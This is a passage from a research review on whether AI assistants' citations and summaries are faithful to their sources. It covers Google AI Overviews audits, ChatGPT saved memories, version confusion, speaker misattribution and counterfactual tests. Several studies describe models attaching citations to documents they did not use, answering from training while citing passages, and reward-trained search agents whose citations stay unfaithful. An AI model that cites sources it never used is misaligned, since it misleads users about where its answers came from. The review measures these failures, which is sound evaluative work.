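AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google (2024) said they were built to show only information that top web results back up. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this claim in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by entering 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Of these, 7,583 produced an overview.

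They automated both steps of the audit with a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast. The model first rewrote each overview as a list of claims that each stated one fact and made sense alone. It then compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
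| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but the pages it cited described a flyby that never entered orbit. Another named a Coachella ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned.

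Human annotators checked both steps. In 100 overviews, fewer than 2% of the extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed about a sixth of the facts. The annotators disagreed with the model on two of 100 labelled claims, both times because its label was too lenient.

The result looks much worse when counted by answer, since only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each. If unsupported claims had been distributed at random, about 22% of overviews of that length would have had none, so the failures were clustered, as they were in the TikTok test. In 64 overviews, no claim had support.

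The 11% could be too high for two reasons. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages also changed before the researchers saved them. Fewer than half of the claims about climate topics had support, mainly because weather sites had updated their forecasts in the meantime. Auditors of a personal archive would have the same problem with shared documents that colleagues keep editing.

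The 11% could equally be too low as a measure of source misattribution. The audit compared each claim with all of an overview's cited pages, so a claim linked to the wrong page still passed if another cited page supported it. In the lease folder, "60 days" with a link to the old lease would pass if the answer cited the renewal elsewhere.

An earlier test of the same product measured both whether its answers were accurate and whether the linked pages supported them. At the request of *The New York Times*, a start-up called Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with one correct answer each. According to the newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of the overviews were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of accurate answers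 whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

The product's answers thus became correct more often but harder to check. Oumi's figure of 56% is a share of whole answers, and by that measure Xu and colleagues' figure is 58% rather than 11%. The 56% and 58% are not strictly comparable, since Oumi's figure covers only correct answers to short factual questions.

A Google spokesman told the newspaper that Oumi's test had "serious holes". The company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble real searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a longer reply, in which Google added that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. Wrong answers in SimpleQA would mainly distort the accuracy figures, because Oumi judged support by comparing answers with web pages. The objection to AI grading applies to both the accuracy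 and support figures. It would also apply to Xu and colleagues, although they published human checks of their grader. Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google's own list of trending queries, so the complaint about unrealistic questions does not apply to their study.

### Messages and memories

Comparable audits of assistants for email, notes and office work are hard to find, even though companies sell them widely. This is probably because outside auditors can open a web page but not someone's mailbox. Two cases come closer to private data.

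In the older case, the BBC complained in December 2024 about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarize a user's notifications. The feature had merged several BBC News alerts into a summary with the false headline that the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name. After further errors, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

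The phone had correctly identified the app that sent the alerts, but it displayed the model's wording as the BBC's. Email assistants that summarise a message under its sender's name risk the same misattribution. A reader who never opens the message has no reason to suspect that the sender wrote something else.

More systematic evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined ChatGPT's saved memories, short notes about a user that the assistant can draw on in later conversations. Eighty people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and donated them for research. Sixty-five of the histories contained a total of 2,050 memories. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of these, and ChatGPT had created the rest without such a request.

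The researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each user's conversation history supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The last two groups amount to roughly three memories per user. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

The weakly supported memories resemble Gemini's mistaken guess about a buyer's taste in music, which it based on concert tickets. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That may be true, but the user never said it. Once ChatGPT has saved the guess, later answers can present it as something the user disclosed.

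Some of the unsupported memories may be accurate. For example, ChatGPT saved one user's name after the user uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. The opposite error is also possible, because the history given to GPT-4o included earlier memories, and a wrong one could count as support for a later one.

The ratings from GPT-4o are better evidence than Dash and colleagues' headline figure, which is that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. That figure is only the average share of a memory's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history. It was 47% when they compared memories with only the latest message, and it rose as they added more text. Part of that rise is inevitable, since a longer text contains more words. Word overlap also can't detect a reversal of meaning, because "wants to leave the flat" and "does not want to leave the flat" share most of their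 words.

### Citing during or after writing

Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that cite while writing with four that cite afterwards, nearly all of them built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Two library staff checked 100 results for each method on each of four public datasets. The evidence supported every claim in 78% of results from methods that cite afterwards, against 69% from methods that cite while writing. The raters also found fewer citations that were invented or pointed outside the collection when methods cited afterwards (37% against 41%).

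The automatic scores varied more by dataset. Each dataset lists the correct citations, and coverage is the share of them that appear in the answer. The match score combines precision and recall against the same list.

| Dataset | Coverage: during | Coverage: after | Match score: during | Match score: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
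| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Citing after writing found more of the right sources in every test, though barely more for scientific papers. Citing while writing had a clearly better match score only on FEVER, the fact-checking test, where it scored 94% but found only 27% of the reference citations. By the published definitions, finding 27% of them limits the match score to about 43%, so the 94% probably covers a smaller set of claims.

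Citation timing mattered less than search. On FEVER, adding a search step to the cite-while-writing approach raised its match score from 27% to 77%. The comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate timing, because their more advanced methods also differed in other ways. The match score counts only citations on the reference list, which is a drawback for personal archives, where several records may support the same claim.

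Google's AI Overviews similarly add links after the model writes its response from search results, according to a November 2026 Google document quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). The links go to pages that support the information in the response. Google's systems choose which of them to display by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. These criteria don't include whether the model used the page.

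Every audit of this type tests only whether a document supports a claim, not whether the model used it. The rise in unsupported but correct overviews could mean that Gemini 3 drew more on its training. It can answer many questions that way, since in Google's own tests the model was wrong only 28% of the time when working alone. But it might equally have read a page that the overview did not link to. Supported claims are just as ambiguous, because a post-rationalised citation counts in full towards both precision and recall.

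## Controlled tests of confusion between similar documents, people and authors

In controlled tests of source confusion, researchers give a model one correct source and one or more plausible but wrong ones, then count how often the answer or citation uses a wrong one. Most of these tests use invented or public text, so their error rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an assistant will misread a user's own files.

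### True statements about the wrong drug or the wrong suitcase

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, describes clinical assistants that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. An assistant makes the same mistake when it applies a flatmate's lease to the tenant. Every claim in such an answer can come from a real document with a real citation, so an automated check for invented claims does not detect the error.

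One study tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, the models made it 8% to 87% of the time. Extra training on medical text raised the rate to as much as 86.7%. These are worst-case figures by design. In a system already in use, the rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The rate may be higher for new drugs because the search step finds little about them and fills the prompt with passages about older ones. A personal archive has the same imbalance when a new job or insurer has produced three emails and the old one produced hundreds.

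Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The wrong-drug error disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. A search step that kept out the wrong drug's trials might therefore replace one error with another. A separate check on whether the cited evidence applied to the drug in the question caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged contained one. The same check would be harder to run on the lease folder, where the clause and the tenant's name are on different pages.

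A model can also identify the right source and still answer from the wrong one. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (Song, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested two speech models, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio, which answer questions about what they heard earlier in a conversation. Each test contained two spoken sentences, for example that a woman's backpack is orange and that her suitcase is purple, followed by a question with four options. In this example, MOSS answered "orange" for both objects. Over 4,096 questions, MOSS chose the answer from the irrelevant sentence 15.1% of the time and MiMo did so 5.3% of the time.

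The researchers then checked whether the models had mixed up the sentences. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the sentence the question concerned and the option that matched each sentence. All the probes were right on 79% of MOSS's errors and 95% of MiMo's. The models mostly had the information they needed, but the irrelevant sentence had changed how much attention they gave each option. In some pairs of tests, changing only the irrelevant sentence made a right answer wrong. Copying part of the attention calculation from the successful run into the failed one corrected 269 of 273 such errors in MOSS and 113 of 123 in MiMo.

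Both models gave the irrelevant sentence's answer more often when the options were listed. On 2,048 matched questions, MOSS did so 175 times with options and 151 times without, and MiMo did so 94 times with options and 22 times without. Assistants usually answer without a list of options, so the rates without options, about 7% for MOSS and 1% for MiMo, are the better guide.

In a second test, with recordings of people reading aloud, the researchers swapped two neutral clips for two that each mentioned a wrong option. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points for MOSS and 8.6 for MiMo. With transcripts instead of audio, it fell by 1.5 points for MOSS but 17.9 for MiMo, so text is not necessarily safer than speech. With the number of clips fixed, each extra mention of a wrong option raised that option's score. If document assistants behave the same way, an outdated figure repeated in a dozen forwarded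 emails has an advantage over the current figure in one.

### Superseded versions

In tests by Stuhlmann and colleagues on software manuals and UK statutes, a fairly simple version index could raise accuracy. With one of the four models, a plain filter on document and version labels reached 85.5% accuracy on the software questions, almost the same as a more elaborate graph of versions (86.1%). The full system, which also stored a list of the changes between versions, reached 94.4%.

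The stored list of changes helped because a version label doesn't show when something began. A passage labelled 3.13 shows that a feature existed in version 3.13 of a program, but not that version 3.12 lacked it. Without the list, the models still had the version of every passage, but about 88% of their failures on questions about software changes were confident wrong answers rather than replies of "I don't know". A tenant who asks when the notice period went up to 60 days is asking the same kind of question, since the renewal may give the new term without mentioning that it is new.

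Stuhlmann and colleagues graded answers, so the failures they counted mix poor searching with poor reading. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, removed the search step by putting every version in the prompt. They gave 39 models a long list in which later entries, such as "visual art: baroque", replaced earlier ones, such as "visual art: impressionism". The list covered 46 categories with 3 to 300 values each, and entries from different categories were mixed together. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

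Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3% as updates accumulated. Accuracy on the first value fell later. It was still 96% with 50 values per category, then dropped to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category in 56.1% of cases, no value in 42.5%, a value from a different category in 0.7% and an invented value in 0.2%.

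Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 had almost perfect scores on first values but ranked 35th of 39 on latest values, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had nearly equal scores on both. Results also varied between runs. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the random list. A user who found a few answers correct in one session would therefore learn little about accuracy in the next.

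Wang and Sun had already found the decline for latest values in *Unable to Forget* (2025). According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy fell towards zero even though the right value came immediately before the question, and it fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of outdated values grew by a given factor. As the number of updates increased, the wrong answers shifted from recent values to much older ones and finally to values that had never appeared. Chattaraj and Raj saw almost no invented values, even among the errors on their longest lists, so the last stage may depend on the choice of models or word lists.

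A weight log or a running budget can easily contain 300 values for one quantity. A lease folder rarely holds that many versions and is closer to the easiest condition, which had three values per category and in which the average model made mistakes about 6% of the time. Even in that condition, the list had 138 entries, and the question named the category exactly.

Source-monitoring theory predicts more confusion between sources that are more alike, and these results are consistent with it. Errors rose as similar items accumulated, and wrong values came from the right category about 80 times as often as from the other 45 categories combined. Part of that ratio is unsurprising, because a model asked for an art style is unlikely to answer with a programming language. Longer lists also contain more competitors and more text, but the competitors are not necessarily more alike. Stuhlmann and colleagues'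 statutes, which repeat the same phrasing throughout, produced lower scores than the software manuals, but the statutes were also much longer. Unlike Johnson, Foley and Leach's study of imagined voices, none of these experiments varied how alike two sources were while keeping the rest of the task the same.

In standard experiments where people learn pairs of words, new pairs usually disrupt memory for old ones more than the other way round. All 39 models showed the opposite pattern, so an assistant reading a long history may be especially prone to report an outdated value. With three values per category, the models did about equally well on first and latest values, so there is little reason to expect this bias in a folder with three leases.

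### Remarks credited to the wrong speaker

A meeting transcript can name the wrong speaker before an assistant reads it. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares transcription systems on whether they recognise the same speaker across several recordings. The ranking of commercial systems changed when each speaker had to keep the same label across all the recordings, rather than only within each one. A wrong label can attribute a decision or a task to someone who never agreed to it. If an assistant repeats the error and cites the transcript, a user who checks the citation will find the same wrong name.

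Other errors arise when an assistant condenses a conversation into stored notes. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write long workplace chats between simulated colleagues with different roles. The right answer to some questions depends on who asks. For example, "token" might mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions about decisions that the group had later changed, the highest score was 27.1%, and on questions with ambiguous terms it was 37.7%.

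Yang and colleagues trace the problem to memory systems designed for one user, which overwrite the older of two conflicting statements. That works if one person has changed their mind, but if two colleagues disagree, the system keeps only the later view. A basic keyword search over the original messages scored 43.2%, close to the best memory system, which suggests that condensing the messages discards useful information. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a search-based assistant had failed.

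Owolabi's *SocialMemBench* (2026) found a larger gap in social group chats. Four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18, while a model given the whole conversation scored 0.37. Attribution was among the weakest areas. One explanation, from *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), is that a system that stores a fact without separate fields for its source and subject can merge the person who said it with the person it concerns. If Sam writes that Priya wants to leave the flat, for example, the note might record only that Priya wants to leave, or even that Sam does. Summaries of a whole group can also turn one member's opinion into a consensus, much as the assistants in the TikTok test turned a senator's view into a fact.

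The overall scores from both group-chat benchmarks combine many kinds of question, so they do not measure how often an assistant credits a remark to the wrong person. To measure that, a tester would need to ask who made each remark and count wrong names separately from missing ones.

### Labels that name an author

Documents in a personal archive usually come with an author's name, and the name can change which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues took 500 questions from each of two public datasets of search queries. For each question, they gave a model a set of retrieved documents, only one of which the dataset listed as containing the answer, and asked it to answer with citations. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and an early version of GPT-4.

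All three often cited the wrong document even without author information. On the first dataset, 36% to 52% of their citations pointed to a document other than the listed one. Some of those documents may have supported part of an answer, so the true error rate could be lower.

The researchers then labelled each document as written by either a human or a large language model (LLM). In the best-controlled version of the test, humans had written all the documents and only the labels changed. The first condition labelled the right document "human" and the others "LLM", and the second reversed the labels. The table gives the results for the first dataset.

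| Model | Citations to the right document, labelled "human" | Citations to the right document, labelled "LLM" | Correct answers, "human" label | Correct answers, "LLM" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

A false label thus lowered citation precision by between 3 and 12 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct answers. In effect, the label changed which document was cited for much the same answer.

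The models favored documents labeled "human" even when a language model had rewritten every document, so writing style cannot explain the effect. Across all their comparisons, Abolghasemi and colleagues found differences of 3 to 18 points. They also found a bias when they replaced "human" with people's names, which is closer to how an email identifies its author.

Averages understate how much the labels affected individual answers. In one comparison, adding accurate labels lowered Mistral's overall precision by 5.5 points, but its precision on a typical question rose or fell by 16 points. The labels evidently improved some citations and worsened others.

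Many archives now mix people's own messages with AI-written summaries of them. If newer models share this preference, an assistant may take a date from a meeting summary marked as AI-generated and cite a colleague's email instead. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

A model may not be able to correct such a citation when asked. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions.

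### What archive benchmarks grade

Several benchmarks simulate a personal or workplace archive, but most do not grade citations. Christmann and Weikum built PerQA to test their ReQAP system on questions about the lives of invented people. *ColaBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personal agent could combine what a user had told it with rules from reference documents. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used authentic workplace documents from the web, such as official reports and statistical yearbooks. *Personalize Before Retrieve* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured only the search step, partly on PersonaBench.

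| Benchmark | Material | Main result | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerQA | 20 invented people with about 40,000 events each; 3,500 questions | 14.9% for GPT-4o with ordinary search, 38.6% with ReQAP | The right answer |
| ColaBench | 10 invented users, 13,033 documents, 349 tasks | 86.25% for the best method | The right answer |
| AGORA | 9,664 workplace documents, 362 questions | 59.4% for the best of eight models | The right number |
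| PersonaBench | Personal histories | 45% of relevant passages in the top five results, averaged over three search models | The right passages found |

Each question in AGORA has a single numerical answer that a program can check. If a figure had not changed, a model that copied it from a superseded report would get full credit even if it named the wrong report as its source, while a model that read the right reports but added the figures wrongly would get none. Guo and colleagues discarded any question that a model could answer without the documents, so a high score is unlikely to come from training alone. Scores also varied by subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, answered 72% of the business questions but 41% of the finance questions.

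Citations in a personal archive are difficult to grade, as an example from PerQA shows. One of its questions is how often the user ate Italian food after a workout. The answer depends on many calendar entries, emails and fitness records, so no single document is the right one to cite. ReQAP displays the records behind each answer, but PerQA does not score whether they are the right ones. A count can be right by accident if the system includes one meal that doesn't qualify and misses one that does.

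ColaBench comes closest to what a citation test would need, because it records which of the user's messages and which documents each answer depends on. In one task, a user asks about a grant for people who care for a relative, which requires the relative to live with the applicant. The user has mentioned caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease in one conversation and living alone in another. The researchers' method also instructs the model to keep track of who said and did what, and to leave a source uncertain when the records don't specify it. Their main score is the accuracy of the final answer, but a tester could use the benchmark's list of relevant messages to check whether an assistant credits the right one for each condition.

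## Experiments on whether an answer came from the cited passage or from training

A citation can pass an audit even if the model never used the cited document. To test whether the model used it, researchers change the documents and ask the same question again. Two studies copied words from an answer into another document to see whether the model would then cite that document. A third changed a fact in the documents to see whether the answer would change to match.

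### Copying an answer's words into another document

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), the first version of their 2025 paper, Wallat and colleagues derived two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its answer or get the answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. Their experiment used the second test.

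The experiment tested for post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer first and finds a citation for it afterwards. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, which the model has already learned in training. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the first document without having used it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

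The experiment had four steps:

1. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents, answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, and cited Wikipedia passages.
2. The researchers took a short statement that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
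4. They counted how often the model now cited the altered document for that statement.

Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage doesn't make it support any claim, so the researchers took a citation to that passage as a sign of post-rationalisation. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

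The paper's abstract gives the result as "up to 57%" of citations, the highest of three rates from a test designed to provoke the error. It does not estimate how often the error happens in ordinary use. The model repeated the original statement in only 63–70% of its second answers, and the 12% rate for random documents appears to leave out the rest. Counting all 1,344 random-document tests would lower that rate to about 9%.

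More importantly, the researchers did not report how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added words. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document alongside the right one. Wallat and colleagues themselves called for control conditions and tests on more models.

### Subtracting what happens without the copied words

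Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added the missing control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. From each cited sentence, they copied four consecutive words to the end of another passage. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the original passage and the altered one.

In one example, the researchers asked the model who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

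The control measured how often the model still cited the passage after the copied words were removed, and that rate was subtracted. The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| A passage from another question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
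| A passage cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

The control rate in the first row has to be zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer, and the researchers had picked the passage because that answer did not cite it. In the last row, they had picked a passage that the answer already cited somewhere, so the control rate has to be 100%. Without that control, the 84% would reflect how the passages were selected rather than how the model behaves.

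That last comparison included citations anywhere in the answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the copied statement, so it does not refute their 55%. When Khan and Bhuyan also counted only citations for the matching sentence, copying the words raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 points, depending on the dataset.

The study that used uncited passages as a control found unfaithful citations at rates of 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. These rates are far below the other study's 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and citation rules, so the control alone does not explain the gap.

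### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether a common way of training search agents makes their citations more faithful. This training uses reinforcement learning and rewards the agent when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Three agents trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, started from the same Qwen model, so the researchers could compare each agent with that model.

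None of the three trained agents improved measurably on the original model. On Natural Questions their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original. R-Search did worse on the web-text questions, with a rate of 5.9% against the original model's 2.9%, and this was the only difference too large to put down to chance. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward. The researchers suggest penalizing the agent during training whenever a citation follows the copied words.

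The study rules out a large improvement but not a moderate one. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the margin of error runs from a drop of 6.9 points, which would halve the rate, to a rise of 4.2. The researchers also supplied five fixed passages and turned off the search that the agents had relied on in training. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two rates are based on somewhat different questions.

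Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the copied words also allow a more charitable reading. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and after the change the words were in the cited passage. The cartoon was still a poor citation, because four words of an unfinished sentence do not establish who played the Joker in the film. But this does not show that the answer came from training, since the model could have taken it from the article about Ledger, which was in the prompt both times.

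Both experiments therefore show more about how a model chooses a citation than about where it got the answer. Shared wording can lead a model to cite the wrong document. In the lease folder, a model might cite an email about a gym membership that mentions "60 days' notice" when it should cite the renewal.

### Changing a fact and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the answer itself by counterfactual substitution, which corresponds to the first of Wallat and colleagues' two tests. They gave each of six open models 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia.

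One question asked who played Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The test went as follows:

1. The researchers looked for a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. Here it was 1977, the year of the film.
2. They changed 1977 to 1952 everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
3. They asked the question again. If the model wrote 1952, it must have taken the year from the passages. If it wrote 1977, it must have used its training, because 1977 was no longer in the prompt.
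4. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages, none of which contained that year.

In the opposite case, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the same model repeated that date and cited them, so the citation was faithful even though the answer was false. The researchers skipped questions that already contained the number, because the model could have read it there. They also discarded most answers that contained both numbers or neither.

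The label applies only to the number. The film question asked for an actor, and the model may have taken Jerry Reed's name from the passages even though it took the year from training. The rates below are therefore shares of the numbers the researchers could test, not of whole answers.

| Model | Numbers from training | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
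| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

Larger Qwen models answered from training more often, probably because they had learned more facts that could compete with the passages. The evidence for this trend comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, since the 3B and 7B models had almost the same rate. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

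The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the numbers that came from training, about as often as they did for numbers from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a citation whether a number came from the passages or from training. The two smallest models cited both kinds of number much less often because they had trouble following the citation format.

The result also depends on how far the researchers moved the date, which was normally 18 to 40 years. When they moved it only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved it 120 to 200 years, the rate rose to 16.3% and 17.6%, respectively. A model is right to reject a date that places a modern film in the nineteenth century, so Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest shift the closest to a test of provenance alone.

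In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer included both the changed number from the passages and the number learned in training, with an objection that the source looked wrong. One such answer described the dates in the source as ones that "seem unusually high". The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

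For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples of a cited answer in the prompt to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

### The titles that inflated the rates

In an earlier version of the test, the researchers changed the text of each passage but left its title alone. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read that year in the title, but the researchers would have counted the answer as coming from training.

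The error came to light when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. The correction changed the rates considerably:

| Model | Questions | Rate with titles left alone | Rate with titles changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
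| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 (long explanations) | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |

Abbas and colleagues describe the original rates as about twice as high as they should be, but the original rates ranged from less than 1.5 times the corrected rate for Llama to nearly 7 times on QAMPARI. The corrected rates for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on only four and three cases, respectively.

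After the correction, three new annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the altered passage while objecting to it.

In a personal archive, the original number could remain in many more places. A tester who changed "60 days" in the renewal would also have to change it in the file name, the covering email, every quoted reply and any summary the assistant had saved. If the tester missed one copy, an answer taken from that copy could look as if it came from training.

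### Detecting a citation the model did not use

Counterfactual substitution requires generating a second answer to every question from altered documents. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared ten methods for detecting numbers that came from training without generating another answer. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a number from training as more suspicious than a number from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

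| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions for the number itself when it gets the passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, measured over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute to the sentence's probability | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the sentence, according to an entailment checker | 0.51 |

Developers often check citations automatically with an entailment checker, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Four such checkers all performed at about chance.

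The best methods compare the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact point in the answer where a number appears. Suppose the model gives "1977" a probability of 95% without the passages and 98% with them. The passages changed little, so the number may have come from training. For a tenant's rent, the probability without the lease would be spread over hundreds of amounts, and with the lease, most of it would move to one amount. One version measures this change as a fall in entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are.

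Averaging over a whole sentence weakens the signal because most of its words have nothing to do with the number. The model's predictions with the passages present reveal almost nothing on their own, since the model assigns the answer high probability whether it came from the passages or from training. Comparing predictions with and without the passages takes little compute because it requires only two runs of the model and no new text.

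The 0.79 figure is optimistic for practical use, because the researchers specified which number to examine. When the method had to search the whole answer for the most suspicious number, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method was also weakest on the models with the highest rates, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why most warnings would be false

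Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 numbers, and 82 of them come from training, as the rate for Qwen2.5-7B would imply. A detector with an AUROC a little under 0.8 might flag half of those 82 and 15% of the other 918. That would be 41 correct flags and 138 false ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false flag. If a missed error is *c* times as harmful, and a share *p* of the flags is correct, flagging is worthwhile when *pc* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). If the two are equally harmful, more than half of the flags must be correct. In the best result that Abbas and colleagues obtained, 45% were correct, so under this assumption flagging did more harm than good on all six models.

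A tenant might spend a minute on a false flag but lose a month's rent over a wrong notice period, so penalizing the two errors equally is a poor assumption. When the researchers penalized a missed error three times as heavily as a false flag, flagging reduced the total penalty by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three.

A deeper problem is that the method measures what a model knows rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Among those 220 numbers, the method's AUROC fell to 0.65.

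### What the entailment checkers missed

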